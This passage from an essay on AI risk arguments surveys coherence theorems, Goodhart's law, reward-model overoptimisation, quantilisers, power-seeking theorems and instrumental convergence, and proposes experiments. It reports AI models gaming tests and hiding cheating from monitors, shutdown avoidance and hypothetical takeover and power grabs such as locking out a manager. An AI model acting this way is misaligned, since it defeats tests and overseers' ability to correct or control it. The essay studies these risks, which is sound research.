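The full coherence argument is that an agent that breaks any of these conditions is open to a sure loss, that an advanced AI would not leave itself open to one, and that it would therefore behave like a utility maximiser.

### Whether coherence predicts any behaviour

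In 2018 Shah replied that this conclusion predicts nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the twitching robot illustrates. Even the victim of a money pump may be maximising one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences seem circular, but it may have wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, in which case it got exactly what it wanted for three pennies. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to fly to Paris and later pays it again to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend time in Paris.

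Shah thinks an argument for danger has to explain separately why AI would be goal-directed. He doesn't conclude that AI will lack goals, and he thinks some explanations are plausible. He also suggests imagining a world without chance, where the AI can foresee exactly what will happen. A superintelligence should be just as dangerous there, but coherence would amount to little more than having a consistent ranking of outcomes, and it would be very odd if that were enough to make an AI take over the world.

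Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Developers train AI agents by scoring their results, and strategies that go round in circles score worse. An AI could in principle like making circular trades, but this training would remove that preference. He thinks evolution did something similar to animals, which mostly behave as if they rank their desires.

This is a good reason to expect AI that cares about results. But, as defenders of Shah answered, it is a prediction about how companies will train AI, and it doesn't follow from the coherence argument. One of them imagined a class of teenagers playing with a pretend stock market. They only want the share prices to show their favourite silly numbers, such as 666, so they leave easy profits untouched. Somebody objected that these players would soon run out of money and that players who traded coherently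 would dominate the market. That is true only if some of the class want money, because otherwise nobody would take the profits. Competition therefore makes agents coherent about the things other agents are competing for, but not necessarily about anything else.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, makes the extra assumption explicit. The agent in their model cares only about the state of the world at one final moment. It gets nothing for the steps along the way, so we can't explain a wasteful route by supposing that the agent preferred it. The agent also has to prefer some final states to others, because otherwise all its actions would be equally good. A coding agent whose training rewards only working software is closer to this model than a twitching robot is.

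### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Elliott Thornley attacks a different part of the coherence argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

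Thornley thinks that a capable agent could have incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar piles would make her prefer that pile. But she may still prefer neither the egg with the dollar nor the album. Thornley says that she then has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, which the completeness condition rules out.

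A money pump can exploit people with gaps in their preferences. The woman starts with the egg, and someone offers her the album for it. She might accept, since she doesn't prefer the egg. They then offer her the egg back for the album and a dollar, and she might accept that too. She ends up with the egg again but a dollar poorer, when she could have just kept it.

However, her preferences don't require her to make both trades. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg, she keeps the album. The rule protects her from every pump of this kind. It also never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming and that she can think ahead. If every option at the second stage were worse than something she could have had at the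 first, she would have foreseen this and not made the first trade.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore avoid sure losses without becoming a utility maximiser. The other conditions are in doubt too, because the most careful money-pump arguments for them, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

Part of the dispute that followed was over the meaning of "coherence theorem". One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* pointed out that Yudkowsky uses the term more loosely, for any result in which an agent that avoids some kind of self-harm must be consistent in some way. Shah offered a small theorem of this sort. If an agent puts a price on every swap between possible worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences can't go in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding circles is not the same as maximising expected utility.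 Shah acknowledged that the agent also has complete preferences by construction, since it puts a price on every swap. Both agreed that completeness is open to doubt.

A more serious challenge was to describe a highly capable and useful AI that has gaps in its preferences and isn't obviously stupid. Someone suggested three ways such an AI could arise. It might lack the resources to compare every option with every other, it might learn human values along with their gaps, or its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. The second seems the most likely, since language models learn from what people write.

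Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict what an AI will do. This is partly right, because in the middle of the trades the woman acts as if she preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. But if someone offered her the same two things on another day, when she hadn't just given up an egg, she could choose either. To predict her choice, we would have to know what she had turned down.

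Gaps in an AI's preferences could make it less dangerous. An AI with a gap between two outcomes may not pay even a dollar to swap one for the other, so it won't take every opportunity that a maximiser would. But it can still have strong preferences between other outcomes. For example, an AI could be unable to choose between the egg and the album and still clearly prefer to control the world's computers.

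### Pressure towards coherence

Although Grace doubts that AI will become a utility maximiser, her 2021 essay defends a modest version of the coherence argument against Shah's criticism. She accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but says it can make some behaviour more likely. She also distinguishes between behaviour that somebody could describe as coherent and preferences that actually fit together. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree.

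In another example, a software assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for one that includes morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the $5 one. The assistant may just like agreeing to things, but if it wants the user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to revise how it weighs the two.

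Grace describes three ways this pressure could work. An agent could reform itself to become more coherent, its designers or training could make it so, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones. She guesses that a reformed agent would want much the same things as before and waste less. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen might settle on twelve, but it probably wouldn't start wanting to ride a dolphin. It would then push harder towards its goals, much as a car gets further with one driver than with two who take turns and want to go in different directions.

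By 2022 Grace had thought of a way for reform to fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a circle, because it now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to both oranges and pears, and pears to apples. Grace thinks failed repairs like this are probably rarer than successful ones, but she isn't sure.

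She doesn't know how strong the pressure is either. It hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In the Allais paradox, for instance, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Together these preferences break the independence condition, because the second choice differs from the first only in that both options have an 89 per cent chance of nothing in place of an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Human incoherence is only limited evidence about AI, because engineers can change a program much faster than evolution changes a brain.

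Grace and Shah ended up close to agreement. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary that Shah approved, Grace accepted his point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Shah accepted that an agent with weak goals could come under pressure to pursue them more strongly. He mainly doubts the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all. Neither knew whether the pressure becomes strong as soon as a system has slight goals, or only when it is already close to being a maximiser. In the second case, Grace's weak pseudo-agents could stay weak for a very long time.

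### Whether AI would bother to avoid sure losses

Bales thinks the full coherence argument fails but a weaker version survives. One problem with the full argument is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an AI that considers some outcome infinitely bad, and so would pay a penny to remove a risk of it, whether that risk is 1 per cent or one in a billion. This may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, because the AI gets a lower risk for its penny.

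He also doubts that an AI would find it worthwhile to avoid every possible sure loss. Company boards face ruthless competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member is consistent. Suppose three directors are choosing where to build a factory:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Leeds | Paris | Rome |
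| Bob | Paris | Rome | Leeds |
| Carol | Rome | Leeds | Paris |

Alice and Carol outvote Bob to rank Leeds above Paris, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to rank Paris above Rome, and Bob and Carol outvote Alice to rank Rome above Leeds, so the group's preferences form a circle. Companies still vote this way, presumably because such circles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

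Somebody can exploit a circular preference only if they know about it and have the right things to trade. People more often take advantage of one another through fraud, threats or better information, and a perfectly coherent AI could still be exploited in all these ways. An AI's developers might therefore protect it better by teaching it more about finance than by removing its last few inconsistencies.

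An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to keep circular preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor would have to lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead preferred A to C, it would give up resources to replace C with A, which is a change for the worse by the original AI's standards.

Bales concludes that training and competition will probably push AI towards behaving like a utility maximiser, though perhaps not very far. He expects the push to be stronger in situations that the AI often faces or where somebody is likely to exploit it. He also accepts Shah's point that predicting an AI's behaviour requires some assumption about its utility function. He suggests that once people know that much about an AI, they may learn more from its goals than from the idea that it maximises utility.

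### Competent pursuit without perfect coherence

Defenders of the argument for catastrophe can accept nearly all of this. Their best answer is that the danger requires only an AI that competently pursues some far-reaching outcome. Shah himself has described a way of thinking that would be dangerous, and his reasoning doesn't rely on any theorem about coherence. The AI considers many plans, predicts their results, scores them by a simple measure that doesn't match what people want, and carries out the plan with the highest score. If taking power from people would raise the score, the AI will tend to choose plans that do so.

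An agent can be powerful without being coherent, as humans are. Grace thinks that humans may not be very far along the scale from thermostat to maximiser, but are already enough like maximisers "to be alarming". Bales's example of company boards also supports the defenders' case. A board of three directors whose votes about a factory form a cycle can still drive every competitor out of business, so evidence that organisations succeed without coherence is also evidence that gaining power doesn't require it.

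The answer does require a goal with a wide scope. Bales gives the example of an AI that gets one unit of utility for each game of chess it wins. Its goal doesn't limit when or where it plays, or how many games it should win, so more computers would always help it, as they would the machine that calculates digits of pi.

Another researcher suggested that an AI with goals in only part of its thinking would tend to become goal-directed throughout, because the part with goals would get rid of the rest. Shah thought this seemed right, but said a proof would have to assume something about the rest of the AI. Grace's household robot, for example, has no part with goals.

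Soares replied to Grace that narrow systems which don't optimise can exist but won't matter. He presumably means that stronger agents will decide what happens. This dismisses the weaker systems too quickly. If weakly agentic systems did most of the world's work, people could use them to guard against the stronger ones, as Grace's comparison of AI agents with humans who have good tools suggests.

The defenders' answer makes the argument more plausible but less conclusive. A utility maximiser takes every worthwhile opportunity by definition, whereas a merely competent agent might pass up the opportunity to take over, just as Thorstad would pass up a chance to rob a bank. An AI's skill at a job doesn't establish that it would have a far-reaching goal, or that it would still be pursuing that goal when it had the chance to seize power, so the defenders have to argue for both separately.

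### Testing whether weak agents become strong ones

One sign that the pressure towards coherence is weak, according to Grace, is that nobody ever sees an incoherent AI make itself more coherent. Researchers could look for such self-reform by giving a large number of AI agents the same circular preference between three suppliers, letting half of them rewrite their standing instructions, and putting them all to work for several months. The results would support Grace's 2021 guess if the agents that could rewrite their instructions removed the circle and also began to take opportunities they had previously ignored. If they only removed the circle, the pressure towards coherence would look fairly harmless.

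A second experiment could put agents with and without circular preferences into the same market, along with traders who are free to exploit those preferences. Bales would expect circular preferences to cost the agents little unless the traders could easily find them. If the incoherent agents quickly lost their money, or their owners replaced them, competition could make the agents in the market more coherent overall even if no agent ever changed itself.

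The effect of training is probably the most important thing to test, because developers are already training AI on long tasks. Researchers could train copies of one model on tasks of different lengths, then give all the copies unfamiliar work in which extra money, computing power or access would help but isn't mentioned. They could count how often each copy noticed such an opportunity, how often it took it, and how often it did so against a person's wishes. If these counts rose steadily with the length of the training tasks, that would suggest that weak agency normally turns into strong agency. Measuring the models' consistency wouldn't be enough, since a model that always refused to go beyond its instructions would be very consistent but take none of the opportunities.

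## Whether stronger optimisation makes a flawed goal catastrophic

Suppose an AI competently pursues some far-reaching outcome, but its goal is slightly wrong. People who expect catastrophe think the error matters more as the AI gets stronger, for two reasons. A strong optimiser is good at finding outcomes that satisfy its goal but aren't what the people who set it wanted. It may also take power from people, because power would help with almost any goal.

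### Goodhart's law

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a reward score. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s, but it also applies to schools, where test results are a fair guide to what children know until teachers start teaching to the test.

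Selecting hard on an imperfect score isn't always harmful. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Answers that score 6 will have an average quality of 3, because on average half of the score is error. If someone picks the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool, its score will tend to overstate its quality by more, but its quality will also tend to be higher.

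Quality falls if the biggest errors are much bigger than the real differences in quality. Suppose nearly all of a model's answers have a quality between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and the score is exactly right for them. But one answer in a thousand is worthless and gets a score of 100 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The developer generates a number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

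| Answers to choose from | Chance that one or more exploit the flaw | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.0 |

Suppose a developer picks whichever answer gets the highest score. The score is right for 999 answers in every thousand, but the answers it gets wrong receive the highest scores. Choosing from ten answers is then much better than taking the first one, but choosing from ten thousand is much worse, because the larger set is very likely to include a wrongly scored answer.

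Quality can also fall because a score leaves something out. Thorstad describes an agent whose developers rewarded it for seeing fewer dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

### Measuring the decline

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Chatbot developers often train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. Each smaller model was a proxy for the gold model, so the researchers could check any answer's "real" value by scoring it with the gold model.

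They put pressure on the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured the pressure by how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. This distance is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new system is than the old one to give the answers it gives. If every answer it gives is eight times as likely as before, the distance is three bits. (Gao and colleagues used natural logarithms.)

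As the distance grew, the proxy score generally kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the distance, and the starting model's gold score is zero, these formulas fit the results well:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\ d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score under best-of-n peaks when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. It falls back to zero when d is 4, which means choosing from about 24 million.

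Larger proxies, and those trained on more data, generally allowed higher gold scores. So the experiment supports the claim that continuing to optimise for a fixed proxy eventually does harm, but it doesn't show that the problem gets worse as AI improves, because the proxies may improve too. It also measured only the quality of text. The researchers could see where the gold score peaked, whereas a developer who relies on human ratings has to estimate when to stop optimising.

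Later work at OpenAI showed that a second proxy can fail like the first. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Bowen Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before all the tests had run. It often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, so another model could catch it. But when the researchers trained it hard to avoid such thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

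A proxy can also reward a means as if it were an end. When an AI saves money, people may approve because of what the money will buy, but a reward model trained on their approval may score saving as good in itself. Strong training on that proxy could produce an AI that pursues resources for their own sake.

### Quantilisers

One way to limit the damage is to optimise less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, who was worried about systems such as an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her *quantiliser* starts with a set of actions that people trust, such as trades that human brokers might make. It ranks them by a proxy, such as expected profit, and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

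The random choice limits the risk:

$$P(\text{disaster with the quantiliser}) \le \frac{P(\text{disaster with a random trusted action})}{q}$$

Suppose that one in 10,000 trusted actions would be disastrous, and that q, the fraction of actions the quantiliser chooses from, is 1 per cent. Out of a million actions, 100 are disastrous, and the quantiliser picks at random from the 10,000 that the proxy ranks highest. In the worst case all 100 disastrous actions are among those 10,000, so the chance of picking one is 1 in 100. Each halving of q adds one bit of selection and can at most double the risk. A maximiser has no such limit, because if the top-ranked action is disastrous, it takes that action every time.

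Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since choosing from n answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely. In the example with the flawed score, choosing from ten answers raises the chance of a worthless one from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of how dangerous the trusted actions are, and people may have no way to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000. The danger of an action can also depend on how many others take it. A trade that is harmless when one broker makes it could crash the market if a million copies of an AI made it at once.

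The bound also covers only a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires ten consecutive steps, each of which a person would take 1 per cent of the time. A person would almost never take all ten, but a quantiliser that chooses each step separately, with q at 1 per cent, could take them all every time if the proxy favoured them. Choosing a complete plan at the start avoids this, but then people have to supply a trusted set of complete plans.

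Making a quantiliser safer also makes it less useful. With q at 1 per cent, it does about as well as the best 1 per cent of the trusted actions. If only one trusted plan in a billion would cure a disease, finding it takes a q of about one in a billion, and the bound is then useless unless disastrous plans are much rarer still. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks in which good actions are fairly common and disasters are extremely rare. If the good actions are hardly better than the average one, an AI that simply imitates people would do about as well.

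### How flawed the goal would have to be

A badly written answer or a foolish trade is far less serious than the end of humanity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of how a flawed goal could lead to catastrophe. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumours to everyone on Earth because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

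Thorstad thinks a story like this needs a particular kind of flaw in the AI's goals. The AI might care far too little about what happens to people, which he calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or it might care about people but value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs their loss, which he calls *rapid swamping*. He accepts that AI systems will have imperfect goals but sees little reason to expect either flaw. Developers would probably make such a mistake if they had to write the goal as a simple formula, but language models already understand a lot about what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

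The refusal shows that GPT-4o knew the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do. The cheating on programming tasks fits poorly with Thorstad's argument, because a model that can write software presumably knows that nobody wants a program to skip its tests. Still, cheating on a test is a small wrong, and a system could do it without being willing to harm anyone.

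Thorstad is right that Goodhart's law doesn't establish that the errors will be catastrophic. Selection picks out the worst errors among the available options, but how bad those are depends on the proxy and on what the AI can do. The argument from power-seeking is meant to show why catastrophe would follow. If it works, an AI with a fairly harmless goal, such as calculating digits of pi, could still threaten everyone.

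### The power-seeking theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that AI would seek power is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, final version 2021). They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. A *reward function* assigns these rewards and represents the agent's goal. They study what the best possible behaviour looks like for most reward functions.

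In a simplified version of their example, the agent can stay for good in any of four states. One is being switched off, one is in a room to the left, and two are in a room to the right. The agent cares only about the long run, so it heads for whichever state has the highest reward.

There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of them, the left room in 6, and one of the places on the right in 12. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off in 18 of the 24 assignments, although none of them includes a separate reward for survival.

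The proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes the left room best, swapping that room's reward with that of one particular place on the right makes that place best. Every assignment that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, so at least as many assignments favour the right as the left. The theorem extends this to much larger problems, including ones that involve chance. If one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as the smaller one.

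Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \times \text{average of } [V^*(s) - R(s)]$$

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being there now, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over possible reward functions. The *discount rate* γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

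*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the guaranteed share of reward rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown in the small example from a half to three-quarters. The pattern can be much stronger in larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that moves into a ghost gets a single "game over" screen, but one that survives can go on to thousands of other situations. The paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

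The theorem assumes an agent that looks ahead. If the agent cares only about the next step, and each next state is equally likely to have the higher reward, it is as likely to go left as right. The theorem also assumes perfect behaviour in a world that the agent can see completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI is rarely perfect, though they expect the main conclusions to hold anyway. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

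Turner later came to think it was a mistake to treat a reward function as an AI's goal. During training, rewards change what an AI tends to do, but the AI may never aim at getting them. On this view, we may still learn something from the theorems about an AI that plans towards a goal of its own, but we can't infer that goal from the rewards its developers chose.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

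Thorstad names the three claims that he separates in the argument from instrumental convergence. For power, they amount to the following:

1. *Goal realisation*: having power would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

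The first claim doesn't imply the second, as Thorstad's unwillingness to rob a bank illustrates. Nor does the second imply the third. Most people want to be paid every month, but very few try to rule the world, which Thorstad thinks is partly because most people wouldn't enjoy ruling it. A defender of the argument has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

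Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that stronger optimisation makes a flawed goal catastrophic, partly because the theorem mainly concerns shutdown. If an AI were already trying to take control of the world, a tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it, but not why it was trying in the first place. The formal definition of power doesn't explain that either, since an AI that wanted to save whales would also seek a better position from which to save them.

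He also thinks the threat in the model would be too easy to remove. Developers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. Once inside, an agent could move freely between the states but never leave the network. If Dreamland were big enough, it would contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most rearrangements of the rewards would favour entering it.

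Turner and colleagues could answer that a sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it abandons the method of counting states. If a thousand dull states are no more attractive than one, we can't infer how much an agent would mind shutdown from the number of states it closes off. Defenders would have to argue that the outside world offers more of what AI systems are likely to care about. That is plausible, but it assumes something about the systems' goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without such assumptions.

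The most important objection is that the rearrangements of the rewards aren't equally likely. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the numbers, three-quarters of the arrangements make a crime his best option, the same proportion that favours staying on in the example with four places. But his upbringing made some arrangements far more likely than others, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. An AI's training would also make some arrangements far more likely than others.

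This objection shows that the theorem can't give the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Their theorem illustrates why this is hard, but evidence of how often designers fail has to come from actual training.

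#### Resources and indifference

An older theorem deals more directly with resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses a model that Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published in 2015, in which an AI allocates resources among regions of the universe to maximise the total value of what happens in all of them. If the AI doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region of its resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere.

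The model is closer to what people fear than a choice between rooms is. For example, an AI that cared only about its data centre might take all the electricity from a nearby town. But this depends on the AI caring too little about the town, or not at all. If it gave the town's welfare enough weight, its best choice under the same model would be to leave the electricity alone. The model therefore shows what an indifferent AI would do, but not whether training would produce one.

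Thorstad complains more generally that the AI in arguments of this kind is clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. Defenders can reply that an AI could understand a reason without acting on it. Bales and colleagues point out that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without first reasoning their way to better values. Thorstad accepts that an AI might understand morality and still ignore it, but he wants an argument that it would.

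### Choosing desires at random

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks how much we could predict about a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about what it wanted. He assigns each way the world could be a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. If Sia then faces a decision with n options, and one of them has a greater than 1/n chance of being the rational choice, there is at least a weak bias towards that option.

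He finds three biases of this kind:

- *Towards less chance.* The value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible results, so it is rarely extreme. When there are several options, the best one is more likely to be a sure thing.
- *Towards keeping the same desires.* Sia is less likely to satisfy its present desires if it stops having them.
- *Towards having more choices later.* If one act leads to a single outcome and another lets Sia choose between two, the best of the three outcomes follows from the second act two-thirds of the time.

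The last result agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow draws a weaker conclusion from it, because having more choices isn't the same as surviving or having more resources. Taking power from people might even reduce Sia's choices, since there would be fewer others to deal with. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build advanced technology would only delay the delivery.

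Gallow also argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he would rather have the time. Some people have replied that a superintelligence could gain resources with so little time and effort that doing so would nearly always be worth it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply makes an assumption about Sia's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as harm to others, but his answer is weaker for time, because if Sia could take over a bank's computers in a second, the milk would hardly be late. Even so, Sia would need a reason to think that the bank's computers would get the milk there sooner.

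The main weakness of this analysis is that nobody will choose an AI's desires at random. Bales and colleagues make this criticism of Gallow, and say that defenders of instrumental convergence also need to pay more attention to the goals AI systems are likely to have. Those goals could make power-seeking more or less likely. A company might train an AI to earn as much as possible, which makes resources immediately useful, or to finish short tasks and stop. A reader of a draft that Gallow posted online also objected that his models contain no actions like the ones that worry Bostrom, such as acquiring resources.

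Other philosophers have attacked particular items on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Defenders of Bostrom's view can reply that the agent still has the goal while it is deciding whether to drop it, and can foresee that dropping it would make the goal less likely to be achieved.

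Bales and colleagues report an objection by the legal scholar Peter Salib to the claim that AI would want to improve itself. If an AI can't control what its improved successor will want, just as people may be unable to control what an AI wants, it may see the successor as a threat.

### The charge of incoherence

Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, published on a forum that October, arguing that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have predicted anything definite. Arepo suspects that no definition can repair it, and thinks that, on the most charitable reading, it predicts AI behaviour poorly. The essay also groups the thesis with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had any data, few of which came true.

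Arepo thinks many people in AI safety still rely on the idea without noticing, and criticises them for applying it to the attack on Hugging Face. This criticism is somewhat persuasive, because agents that adopted the goal from another agent weren't necessarily seeking access to the site to achieve goals of their own.

"Incoherent" is too strong. Gallow's version is precise enough for him to prove some parts of it and reject others, and Turner and colleagues state exactly when their theorem applies. But the precise versions are fairly weak, and nobody has proved the version that would support a forecast of catastrophe. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by Sharadin, identifies something Bostrom's argument lacks and a stronger version would need, which is an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For instance, if money promotes a goal by making success more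 likely, we have to say more likely than what. The record of early predictions doesn't favour either side much, since people who predict that AI will be harmless also often do so before they have the data.

Arepo worries that belief in instrumental convergence could do harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic attitudes. That would be a reason to use the idea carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the idea is true.

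### Why a weaker claim might be enough

Defenders of the argument need only one AI system, or one group of systems, to seek a catastrophic amount of power and succeed, so they can give up the claim that most systems would seek it. *AI Survival Stories* is sympathetic to critics' point that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to wipe people out, but replies that the relevant period could be thousands of years. If the chance of a successful takeover were only 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over a thousand years would be 63 per cent. This assumes that the yearly risk never falls, though people would have a long time to reduce it.

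Deterrence may not protect people, according to the same reply. Countries avoid war partly because each can hurt the other, but humanity may have no way to hurt a much more powerful AI. Like Carlsmith's point that a weak motive is enough if takeover is easy, this argument depends on the AI having a very large advantage.

Some defenders also think that optimal behaviour is a better guide than the critics allow, since developers often use training methods that would reach the optimum under ideal conditions. Anyone who agrees that a system would be dangerous at the optimum, but expects real training to stop somewhere safe, should be able to explain why. The experiment with reward models suggests one possible reason, which is that developers can stop early when results get worse. But they can do that only if they notice the decline, which is much harder when an AI is hiding its behaviour.

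AI that doesn't reason about power in the way these theorems suppose may also be dangerous. *Misguided power-seeking* (Brad Taylor, 2026) argues that training could give a model a tendency to seek power for its own sake, either through reinforcement learning or because the model takes on the character of someone who seeks power. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether a larger plan could work. It could carry out a dangerous attack as part of a takeover that had no chance of success. Instrumental convergence wouldn't explain this behaviour, and people might face it earlier than a well-planned takeover. Taylor concludes that developers should put more effort into limiting what AI systems can do.

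### Evidence about how much power an AI would seek

Researchers could test whether Thorstad's second claim holds without the third by giving AI agents a long task in a simulated company and increasingly serious ways to gain power. An agent could ask for more computing time, use an idle machine without permission, take a machine from another team, or lock out the manager who would take the machine back. An agent that only asked for computing time would support the second claim but not the third. If agents took each further step whenever it helped with the task, Thorstad's comparison with people who don't rob banks would be much less reassuring.

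Researchers should also vary how much the agent would gain by locking out its manager. An agent that refuses whether this would save a minute or a month probably has a real inhibition, but a large enough benefit can persuade one that refuses for a minute and agrees for a month. A more capable system might be able to gain more from the same act. Researchers could repeat the test with different goals, including some that need few resources, to see whether agents converge on the same means.

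Another version could make the extra power useless for the task. Agents that reason instrumentally should then ignore it, so if the tested agents took it anyway, that would support Brad Taylor's explanation. The remedy would also differ, because changing the task would do little to stop an agent with a trained habit of seeking power. Its developers would have to change the training or restrict the agent's access.

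Tests like these can't offer an agent a realistic chance to take over the world, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Records of real incidents would therefore also be useful. After an attack such as the one on Hugging Face, investigators could check whether the agents gained more access than the attack required, whether they tried to keep it afterwards, and whether they used it for anything else.

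## Whether AI systems become more goal-directed as they become more capable

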